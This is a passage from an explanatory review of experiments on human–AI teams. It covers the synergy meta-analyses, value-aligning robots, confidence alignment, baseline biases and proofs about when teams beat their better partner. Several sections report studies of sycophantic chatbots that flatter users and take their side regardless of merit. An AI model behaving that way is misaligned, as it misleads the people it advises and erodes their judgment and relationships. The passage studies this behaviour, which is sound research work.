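That was one of only three experiments that divided the work in advance. In another, the AI classified an image when it was more confident than it predicted the person would be, and otherwise passed the image to the person. Together they classified 84% of the images correctly, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. The average effect across the three experiments was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

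### How far the average can be trusted

The loss of 0.23 changed little when the authors checked it. It was 0.25 without 11 outlying effect sizes, and it stayed between 0.19 and 0.28 when they removed any single effect size, experiment or paper. They found no sign that journals had favoured studies showing synergy. For augmentation, smaller studies tended to report larger gains, and the authors chose not to correct for this, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone may be somewhat too high.

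Results varied widely across the experiments. An estimated 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments and conditions, and the rest is sampling error. The estimated variance of the true effects is 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −2.4 to +1.9. Synergy isn't rare, since 140 of the 315 effect sizes (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy were positive.

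The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Researchers have since tried to work out when synergy occurs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses the same studies according to whether participants got feedback, and *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions for synergy.

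The average has other limits. The entry rule excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, although a team might be most useful there. Hedges' g puts results from doctors, students and paid online workers on a common scale, but a gain for one group isn't equivalent to the same gain for another. Most experiments used a single measure of performance, so the average may miss a person's value in preventing rare, serious mistakes.

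### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues use the hotel-review and bird tasks mentioned earlier, both from the same study, to illustrate how team performance depends on which partner is stronger. The AI alone scored 73% on both tasks. People judging hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the team did worse than the AI alone. In the bird task, people scored 81% alone, and the team outperformed both partners with 90%.

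In the original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), the researchers made up the AI's answers so that every participant would see the same number of errors. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one difficult group, and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, but the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

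About 25 people did each task in each of three arms: without the AI, with its answers, or with its answers plus a warning on the ten difficult items. A warning might say, for example, that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews of that type. The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the arm with warnings. In both tasks, only that arm did significantly better than people alone, and for the birds the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The well-known example of synergy therefore involved a person, an AI and accurate notes about where the AI fails.

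The notes could have helped the hotel team much more than they did. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on one type of review, reversing its answers is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answers on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed them on the ten with warnings would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any of the reviews. The team actually scored 69%, which reflects how participants used the information they had. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but weren't sure whether to overrule it.

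In the bird task, the warnings helped people recover from a mistake the AI introduced. The AI often mixed up two kinds of woodpecker. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only its answers did worse than people with no AI, while people who also got the warnings did about as well as those with no AI. On the ordinary birds, both groups with the AI did better than people alone.

The study's third task, classifying satellite photographs, fits the pattern less well. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, much more often than the AI, yet neither group with the AI did significantly better overall, so having people as the stronger partner evidently doesn't guarantee a gain. The authors think there was little room left for improvement.

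### Generative AI in 2026

Most of the AIs in the 2024 review were older systems that classified or predicted things. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents do nearly all the work, including finding and reading the papers and extracting the numbers. They also update the results as new papers appear. The October version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

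Teams again did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of the effect sizes came with an AI-alone score, and among those, teams did worse than the better partner alone, with g = −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Eight of the 54 experiments behind this figure were outliers. Without them, g is −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

The two 2026 averages come from different sets of experiments. The 2024 analysis included only papers that reported all three arms (people alone, the AI alone and the team), so each experiment contributed to both averages. The 2026 analysis required only people alone and the team. Its augmentation average therefore uses 451 experiments, while its synergy average uses the 54 that also tested the AI alone.

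This rules out some calculations that work for the 2024 data. There, adding the gain over people (0.64) to the shortfall against the better partner (0.23) puts the better partner about 0.87 standard deviations ahead of people alone. The same sum for 2026 gives 0.88, but that number doesn't describe any set of experiments. The experiments that tested the AI alone may be unusual, as the authors say. For instance, researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone when they already suspect that it can do the whole job, which would produce more experiments with a strong AI and lower the average synergy.

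The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teamwork has got worse either, because the intervals overlap and the AIs and tasks are different. In the 2024 review, the average rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which the authors cautiously described as a potential sign of progress. The 2026 result doesn't continue that rise. But as AI improves, it will be the stronger partner in more experiments, and in those experiments teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone. One of the reviewers of the 2024 paper predicted this. Average synergy could therefore keep falling while every team's own score rises.

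The authors also looked for features associated with better results in 2026. Teams that divided the work showed more synergy than those that didn't (p = 0.031). People gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002), whereas explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. The authors treat these findings as ideas for future experiments because they tested many overlapping features without correcting for the number of tests.

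The automated method adds some uncertainty. The authors checked 30 papers at each of three steps (screening abstracts, reviewing full texts and extracting data), which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also had an AI model from a different developer recheck 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

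Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring about the numbers the agents extracted, but it is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all papers. Missed studies are a bigger worry. The agents rejected about 13,000 records based on their titles and abstracts, and a check of 30 can't show much about how many of those belonged in the analysis. The paper recommends larger, independent audits.

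### Alignment in the two meta-analyses

None of these averages compares teams that have a more aligned AI with teams that have a less aligned one. For the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded 11 features of each experiment, such as the type of task and whether the participants were experts, but alignment wasn't among them.

The feature closest to alignment was whether the AI displayed its confidence. Average synergy was −0.12 when it did and −0.29 when it didn't, but the difference was not significant. Even a clear difference would have shown only that displaying confidence helps. In the card game described earlier, every player saw the AI's confidence, but how well it fitted the player's own hunches varied.

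There is probably too little variation in alignment training among generative AI systems to study its effect. Developers put nearly all commercial chatbots through post-training, so most of the teams in the 2026 analysis presumably had an AI with some alignment training. Neither the loss of 0.35 nor the gain of 0.53 shows whether this training made chatbots better teammates, because both figures might have been higher or lower with less aligned versions of the same chatbots.

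Testing for synergy before and after an alignment step wouldn't solve the problem, because the step can change the AI's solo score as well as the team's. In the invented example, an alignment step that goes badly wrong could lower the AI's solo score from 82 to 58 and the team's from 70 to 63, while unaided people still score 60. Before the step, the team was 12 points below its better partner, the AI. Afterwards, it is 3 points above its better partner, now the people. A researcher looking only at synergy would report that alignment had created synergy, even though the team's score had fallen by 7 points.

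The meta-analyses give alignment researchers a reason to think that teams could do much better. In decision tasks where the AI was stronger, people could have matched its score by accepting every recommendation, but on average they fell well short. Some of that loss must come from rejecting good advice, and an AI might reduce it by stating its confidence in a way people could use. A simple test would add a group to the hotel experiment, in which Cabrera and colleagues told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate when it was right 73% of the time. The new group would use the same AI, which would still score 73% alone, but would be told its true accuracy. Comparing the two teams would show whether the false figure was partly responsible for the original team's 69%.

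## The case for comparing with the same team and a less aligned AI

In the suggested rerun of the hotel-review task, the two teams would differ only in the accuracy figure the researchers gave them, so only that figure or chance could explain a gap between their scores. People who want to test alignment argue that any claim about it needs this kind of comparison.

Comparing a team with the same team using a less aligned AI holds more constant than any other control. Unaided people lack whatever alignment adds, but they also lack a chatbot's facts, a second opinion, a reason to spend longer on the task and the novelty of a new tool. Giving the control group its usual tools removes some of these differences but not all. Comparing the team with its own AI working alone measures how much the person helps or hurts, rather than what alignment adds. When both arms are teams with an AI, everything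 they share cancels out, including influences the researchers never thought of.

As the trial by Bean and colleagues illustrated, this control can't show whether the team is worth having. Its defenders accept this because they are asking only whether alignment improves the team.

A harder problem is that the alignment effect is a difference between two AIs, so it depends as much on the less aligned AI as on the aligned one. A researcher can make almost any alignment method look good by comparing it with a bad enough AI.

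### A robot that adopts a person's values

In the simulated search for gunmen described earlier, Bhat and Shi compared an AI that adopted the participant's values with two versions that kept their own values. They ran two experiments, with 30 and 24 students. Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, one with each version of the AI, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour any version.

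The AI scored each option with the formula

R = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost),

where w is the weight on health, between 0 and 1. Two AIs that agree on all the facts can still give opposite advice if they have different weights. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, which reports the second experiment along with a simulation of the same task, gives costs that make this easy to work out. In the simulation, an injury costs 10 and so does the time spent deploying the armoured robot. If the chance of a gunman is p, going straight in costs 10wp on average, while sending in the armoured robot costs 10(1 − w). The armoured robot is therefore the better choice when

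p > (1 − w) / w.

Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on health wants the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above 25%. At a weight of 0.5 the threshold is 100%, so an AI that weights health and time equally has no reason to recommend the armoured robot, however likely a gunman is.

The aligned AI had to work out each participant's weight from their choices, using a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It started with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible weight. After each building, it multiplied each of these probabilities by the chance that someone with that weight would have done what the participant did, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. To calculate that chance, it assumed that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust in the AI, t, and otherwise decide for themselves:

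P(follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t) × q.

Here q is the chance that the person would have picked the recommended option anyway. It is high when the option suits their weights, but always below 1 because people make mistakes.

Suppose the chance of a gunman is 60%, the AI recommends going straight in, and the participant sends in the armoured robot instead. Given the simulation's costs and its setting for how often people err, someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on health would choose the robot about 94% of the time when deciding for themselves, compared with about 12% for someone with a weight of 0.5. The refusal is therefore nearly eight times as likely from the first person, so the AI sharply raises its estimate of the participant's weight on health. If the participant had followed the advice, with trust at 0.5, the evidence would have favoured the lower weight by less than two to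 one, because a trusting person might have followed the advice anyway.

The aligned AI estimated the participant's weight as the average under its updated probabilities, and used that estimate to score its own options. In the first experiment, Bhat and Shi built the prior from the choices of earlier participants in the same game, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, they used a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

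| | AI that assumed shared weights | AI that estimated the person's weights but kept its own | AI that adopted the person's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Informed prior (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
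| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Performance combines the percentages of health and time remaining at the end of the mission, weighted by the preference the participant stated beforehand. Someone who put 70% of the weight on health and finished with 60% of their health and 40% of their time would score 54. The performance differences weren't statistically significant in either experiment.

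With the informed prior, there was no detectable benefit when the AI adopted the person's values. Participants were even less willing to rely on the aligned AI than on the one that assumed shared weights (3.70 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suspect that the aligned AI's small adjustments made it harder to predict. With the uniform prior, participants trusted the aligned AI far more, followed about seven more of its recommendations, felt less frustrated and believed they had performed better.

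Whether adopting a person's values builds trust seems to depend on the weights of the two less aligned AIs, which Bhat and Shi don't give. However, in an earlier report on 12 participants, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain that they also used the uniform prior to set the weights of the AIs that didn't adapt. The average of a uniform prior is 0.5, which is the weight the fixed robot has in the simulation. If the researchers followed the same procedure in both later experiments, the less aligned AIs had weights typical of previous students in the first experiment and weighed health and time equally in the second, although most students probably didn't.

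The trust scores fit this explanation. Between the first experiment and the second, trust in the aligned AI fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.65, while trust in the less aligned AIs fell from above 0.7 to 0.45 or lower. Alignment looked much better in the second experiment mainly because the less aligned AIs were worse. Different students took part in the two experiments, so this isn't a randomized comparison, but the less aligned AIs' weights very likely contributed to the change.

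Both comparators are legitimate. Bhat and colleagues say the uniform prior represents a designer who has no other way of setting the weights. Such a designer has good reason to let the AI learn from each user. A designer who already has data from similar users could give every robot the average weights, and the first experiment found that learning from each user brought no gain over this.

In the simulation, the effect also depended on the person's priorities and the level of danger. Simulated people who put less than half the weight on health trusted the fixed robot about as much as the adaptive one, because its willingness to take risks suited them. Only people who cared more about health lost trust in it, and they lost more when gunmen were common. The mission in the real experiment was fairly dangerous, with threats in 23 of the 40 buildings. Matching values didn't guarantee trust in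 the simulation. When the person and robot were both extremely cautious, trust was low because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome and kept seeing time wasted on empty buildings.

The flat performance scores need a separate explanation. In the second experiment, the aligned team scored 5.7 points higher than the team whose AI assumed shared weights. That is about a third of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real gain of that size. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* also suggests that participants could usually decide without the AI's advice because they could see the estimated danger and search times themselves. In that case, the AI's values couldn't affect their scores much.

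Neither experiment had a group that searched the town without recommendations, which would have tested this explanation. Neither had an arm in which the AI made the decisions by itself, either. It is therefore unknown whether even the aligned AI's advice improved anyone's search, or whether the participants would have done better by always following it.

### Confidence that fits a person's own

In the card game of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, alignment concerns confidence instead of values. The maximum alignment error (MAE) measures the worst violation of the rule for perfect alignment, that red never becomes less likely as the two confidences rise:

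MAE = max [P(red | h, a) − P(red | h′, a′)], over all cases where h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′.

Here h and h′ are the player's levels of confidence that the card is red before seeing the AI's number, and a and a′ are the AI's levels of confidence. Suppose red comes up 55% of the time when the player's confidence is low and the AI's is 40%, but 45% of the time when the player's is high and the AI's is 60%. Both are more confident in red in the second case, but red is less likely, so the MAE, which is zero under perfect alignment, is at least 0.10.

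For each level of AI confidence, the game had one pile with more red cards than that confidence implied and another with fewer. The AI was still calibrated because its confidence was right on average across the two piles. The players' only clue to which pile they had was their own cards, and the bias in those cards made the clue either misleading or helpful.

| Group | What players saw | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
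| Least aligned | Cards biased so that the redder pile looked less red | 0.20 |
| Exaggerated | Cards biased so that the redder pile looked redder still | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | A fair sample of the pile | 0.06 |
| Recalibrated | Cards biased as in the least aligned group, with an adjusted AI confidence | 0.12 |

Each group had about 100 players, who each played 24 rounds. Another 302 people played the least aligned version beforehand to supply data for the adjustment, which brought the total to 703.

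The researchers checked whether each player's final guess matched the majority colour of the whole pile. They analysed rounds that began with a correct guess separately from those that began with a wrong one, because the biased cards misled players more often in some groups than in others. The advantage mentioned earlier, of at least 15 percentage points for the exaggerated and unbiased groups over the least aligned one, applies only to rounds that began with a wrong guess.

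The recalibrated group used an AI with an adjustment that a developer could make in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the rounds of the 302 earlier players by the player's confidence (four levels) and then by the AI's confidence (five bins within each level). For each of the 20 combinations, they calculated the average share of red cards in the piles, and the AI then showed that share instead of its original number. For example, if the AI had shown about 60% in one combination but the piles averaged 70% red, a new player with the same level of confidence would see 70%.

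Recalibration raised the share of good final guesses by only 0.02 compared with the least aligned group, whether the first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for an improvement was very strong when the first guess had been right, but when it had been wrong, the probability that recalibration had helped at all was about 72% (odds of 2.59 to 1).

The 0.02 difference is the better estimate of what aligning the AI achieved. The recalibrated and least aligned groups saw cards with the same bias and differed only in the AI's number, whereas the differences of 0.15 came from biasing the cards, which also changed what the players knew. The MAE supports this, because recalibration lowered it to 0.12, close to the exaggerated group's 0.10, but produced a much smaller gain. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer bins or more data, which is plausible but untested.

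The card game also has most of the arms that the robot experiments lack. Each player's first guess shows how they do without the AI, and the researchers could calculate how accurate the AI would be alone. But the first guess is an imperfect substitute for a separate unaided group, because players knew advice was coming and may have thought less hard.

Twenty-four rounds may also be too few to show everything alignment does. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, under perfect alignment, a player needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and should guess red whenever the AI's number is above it. The game has four levels of player confidence and 12 levels of AI confidence, so the player would have to learn four cut-offs instead of the right guess for each of 48 combinations.

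The proof measures learning by regret, the points a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Let H be the number of levels of human confidence, B the number of levels of AI confidence and T the number of rounds. In the worst case without alignment, regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep regret to about √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on B. In tests on data from the card game and another experiment, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect. If people learn in a similar way, a team with a well aligned AI should improve faster, and a single short session could miss part of the benefit.

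### An AI that anticipates what its partner will infer

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested a different kind of fit between a person and an AI. They randomly assigned each of 400 online workers one of five AI partners for 30 rounds of a game on an eight-by-eight grid. The person could reach two of the four goals and the AI the other two. The pair earned points only if both reached the same type of goal, such as a star, within 20 moves without colliding. They couldn't communicate, so each had to guess the other's target from its movements.

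One AI had trained only with copies of itself. Another had trained with a model of how people move that was built from about 136,000 recorded decisions and did not account for the partner's actions. A third had trained with simulated people who also watched the AI, guessed its goal and changed course in response. The remaining two had trained with varied groups of artificial partners.

The AI that allowed for people's guesses did best with real people, significantly better than the AI that had learned only from their movements (p < 0.0001). The AI trained with copies of itself differed significantly from all the others, and did worse than the one that had learned from human movements. In a separate test, people watching AIs that did nothing to make the goal clear identified it only 55% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, so an AI that allows for this difficulty should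 be a better partner.

Simulations with artificial partners show that which AI performs better can depend on the person it works with. When the partner tried to infer the AI's intentions, the AI that allowed for this scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the one that had learned only from movements. When the partner ignored the AI, the first AI scored 0.58 and the second scored 0.63.

Neither partner could earn points alone in this task, so there is no human-alone or AI-alone score, and the test for synergy doesn't apply. Comparing two versions of the AI still works, an advantage that defenders of this control could emphasize more. The study had no condition that paired two people, so we can't tell whether the best AI was as good a partner as another person would have been.

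This may not count as alignment, because every AI in the experiment had the same goal as the person and differed only in how it predicted the person would behave. The result shows that fitting a partner's expectations can raise a team's score when the two already share a goal, but it isn't evidence about the effect of shared values.

### Sycophantic chatbots

For chatbots, the closest experiments vary sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. A sycophantic chatbot is less aligned in the sense that it puts pleasing people ahead of informing them. Researchers usually make a chatbot sycophantic by changing its instructions, so these experiments test one behaviour, not alignment training as a whole.

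*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and then an AI response that either took their side or agreed with what most people thought. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. People who got the sycophantic version rated their own behaviour as more justified, by 2.04 points for the imagined disputes and 1.04 for the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively.

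Random assignment makes this good evidence that the two kinds of AI affect people differently. But there was no group without an AI, so the sycophantic chatbot may have made people more stubborn, the other one may have made them more conciliatory, or both may have happened. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that this kind of comparison doesn't show how deciding with an AI differs from deciding without one.

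Their own experiment has both controls. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or how to update a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to be more sycophantic, before they made the final choice. For each task, the researchers measured

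D = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down.

If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour, D grows. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that this would happen.

The ordinary chatbot shrank D by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, even though it was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. That version brought people together significantly less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than no chatbot did.

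How harmful the more sycophantic chatbot appears therefore depends on the control, and a trial with only one of these controls would have missed part of the result. The sycophantic chatbot helped people move away from their first leaning less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did no detectable harm compared with no chatbot.

A smaller D isn't always an improvement, because many of the decisions had no right answer. On those that did, the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The experiment had no chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it shows the effect of adding sycophancy to a typical product but not of removing it, which a developer would want to know. A chatbot-only arm would also have shown whether people could have done better on the objective tasks by copying the chatbot's answers.

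Conlon and Schwardmann checked how realistic their comparator was by sending 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and their modified one was much more sycophantic than any of them. They suggest that people who expect a chatbot to flatter them can discount what it says, so flattery misleads them only when there is more of it than they expect. If that's right, a less aligned AI built for an experiment may do more damage in one session than it would after people had got used to it.

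In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The gap between their inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI was also 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

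The researchers chose the neutral AI as their main comparator because active disagreement can have effects of its own. If they had compared the sycophantic AI only with the challenging one, they couldn't have told which of the two caused a difference. Even the neutral comparison leaves some doubt about whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it. Comparing with the no-AI group would settle that. The study measured feelings and relationships, so it doesn't show whether anyone made better decisions.

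The two studies seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, but they compared it with different alternatives. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and an argumentative AI, and 54.6% wanted to go on talking to the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, which already agreed with people a good deal. People may well prefer some flattery to none and still dislike too much of it.

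### Supportive and contrarian teammates

The chatbots in these experiments advised one person at a time. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI as a member of a small group. The researchers randomly assigned 224 university students to 97 three-member groups, which had ten minutes to work out a science-fiction film plot by text chat. Thirty groups had three students. The other 67 had two students and an AI built on GPT-5, which was supportive in 33 groups and contrarian in 34. The researchers told everyone that they were working with two other students, and only about a quarter to a third of those with an AI teammate realized that it was an AI.

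The two AIs had the same knowledge of the task and the same rules for how often to post. They differed only in whether they built on other people's ideas (supportive) or challenged them (contrarian). Students with the contrarian AI were less satisfied with the teamwork and felt less safe speaking up than students in the supportive groups or the human groups. For psychological safety, the difference on Cliff's delta was 0.43 from the supportive groups and 0.41 from the human groups. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen student from one condition gives a higher rating than one from the other, minus the chance of a lower rating. The supportive and human groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or psychological safety.

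The human groups show that the supportive AI made teams no happier than an ordinary student did, and that the contrarian AI made them less happy. Comparing only the two AIs would have suggested that the supportive one made teams happier. Without a neutral AI, however, the experiment can't separate the effect of being contrarian from the effect of replacing a student with any AI that isn't actively supportive.

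It is also unclear which AI was better aligned. Students preferred the supportive one, but a teammate who questions weak ideas may serve them better. In 38% of the contrarian groups, a challenge to an idea led to a proposal combining several ideas, compared with 12% of the supportive groups and 13% of the human groups. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of 92 groups, also found that supportive AIs encouraged consensus and contrarian ones encouraged argument, and that the quality of students' reasoning, but not the amount they talked, predicted how much they learned.

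In the film-plot experiment, the extra argument made no measurable difference to creativity. Jin and colleagues asked each student to write a short plot before and after the discussion, and used software to score each plot on how wide a range of ideas it connected. Scores improved by similar amounts in all three conditions. But they didn't score the plot each group devised together, so the experiment can't show which kind of team produced the best story.

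## Whether the better partner alone is a fair standard

A better aligned AI can improve a team's score and still leave it below the score of the same AI working alone, as in the invented scores at the start. Anyone who expects a team to beat its better partner would call that team a failure. Critics of this standard reply that experiments can overstate how good the better partner is, and that many experiments never gave people a reasonable chance to beat it.

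### Fixing more errors than one causes

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person makes the final decision on each. The person can improve on the AI only in the 10 cases it got wrong, and can do damage only in the other 90. If the person fixes 5 of the 10 errors but reverses 6 of the right answers, the team scores

90 + 5 − 6 = 89.

This person caught half of the AI's errors and kept 93% of its right answers, but the team still did worse than the AI alone.

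In general, let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, f the share of its errors that the person fixes, and r the share of its right answers that the person reverses. The team beats the AI only if

f × (1 − a) > r × a, or equivalently f / r > a / (1 − a).

To meet this standard when the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. In the example the ratio is only 7.5. The ratio has to be above 1.5 when the AI is right 60% of the time, and above 99 when it is right 99% of the time. The standard therefore gets harder to meet as AI improves, even if people judge its answers as well as before.

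The same condition shows how alignment could help a team without making the AI more accurate. If the AI's stated confidence matched the person's hunches more closely, the person might fix 6 errors and change only 4 right answers to wrong ones. The AI alone would still score 90, but the team would score 92.

In October 2026, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi worked out when a team beats both partners on yes-or-no questions. If the team never changes an answer on which both partners agree, it beats them both exactly when two conditions hold in the cases where they disagree. The AI must be wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the person, and the person must be wrong more often than right when the decision sides with the AI. A more general version covers teams that sometimes change agreed answers. For the comparison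 with the AI, that version reduces to the arithmetic above, which compares the errors the team fixes with the right answers it spoils.

The conditions were applied to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI's answer, and then made a final diagnosis. An AI error counts as fixed here if the final diagnosis was right, even when the clinician's first diagnosis was also right.

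| Task | AI errors fixed | Right AI answers spoiled | Clinicians' first answer | AI alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI scans | 203 | 249 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heartbeat traces | 72 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 414 | 702 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 339 | 360 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 55 | 25 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
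| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 546 | 360 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 1,199 | 424 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The team beat both partners in the three tasks where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and did worse than the AI in the four where they weren't. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that when the AI is much more accurate, people can come to rely on it and stop catching its mistakes.

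Their counts don't fit that explanation very well. When the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer about 85% to 91% of the time in the four losing tasks, compared with 64% to 90% in the three winning ones. The losing teams were hurt more by clinicians sticking to wrong first answers. In the MRI task, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the right answer in only 46 of 284 cases. They seem to have trusted the better partner too little. But seven data sets with different tasks and clinicians can't show how an AI's lead affects people's behaviour. Teams would also lose more often to stronger AIs even if behaviour stayed the same, because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors to fix.

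### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that rules such as trusting whichever partner is more confident can always go wrong, even when both partners are perfectly calibrated. Campagner and colleagues build on this result.

A small invented example shows how. A person and an AI each give a probability that the answer is "yes" in 15 cases.

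| Number of cases | Person's probability | AI's probability | Cases where the answer is yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

Both partners are calibrated. Each gives a 90% chance of yes in ten cases, nine of which are yes, and a 40% chance in five cases, two of which are yes. Working alone, each gets 12 of the 15 right. But a team that follows the more confident partner gets only 11 right, because the partners disagree in two cases and the more confident one is wrong in both. Averaging their probabilities also gets 11 right.

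Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner, whatever the task. They show that every reliable rule must follow the same partner essentially all the time. The one exception is when a calibrated partner is completely certain, since such a partner is never wrong. One partner can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to stop obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the partner may be right less than 95% of the time in the cases where the other disagrees.

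The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy for people who know only how confident each partner is. It doesn't make synergy impossible, or even rare. Someone who had seen enough similar cases would notice that the correct answer is always no when the partners disagree. By answering no in those cases, they would get 13 of the 15 right, more than either partner alone. Campagner and colleagues allow for this kind of knowledge by letting the way a team combines its answers depend on the case.

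### The higher of two noisy scores

Using the higher of the two partners' solo scores also sets the baseline too high. Researchers estimate each partner's ability from a limited number of people and questions, so both scores are partly luck, and taking the higher one favours whichever partner was luckier.

If both partners have the same true mean, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard error s, the higher score exceeds the true mean by an average of

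s / √π ≈ 0.56s.

If 25 people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 3 points. The average excess is then 1.7 points, so a team exactly as good as both its partners would appear to lose by that much on average. The excess is smaller if the researchers fix the AI's answers in advance, as Cabrera and colleagues did for the hotel reviews and birds. Only the people's score then varies by chance, and the average excess is about 0.4 standard errors, or 1.2 points.

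The bias shrinks when one partner is clearly better, because the higher score is then nearly always that partner's, and it is as likely to be too low as too high. With both standard errors still at 3, the average excess is 0.6 points if the true means are 3 points apart, 0.15 if they are 6 apart, and about 0.01 if they are 10 apart.

This bias can't explain every loss, because in some experiments one partner was clearly better. GPT-4 scored about 16 points higher than the physicians in the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, and the AI led by 18 points on the hotel reviews. At its largest, the bias is 1.7 points, which with a standard deviation of 15 is a Hedges' g of 0.11, about half the average loss in the 2024 meta-analysis. It would reach that size only if the partners were equally good in every experiment. The bias matters most for close results. If a team scores 1 point below the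 better of two evenly matched partners, the bias alone could account for the difference. Using separate data to decide which partner is better would avoid the problem.

### No chance to learn

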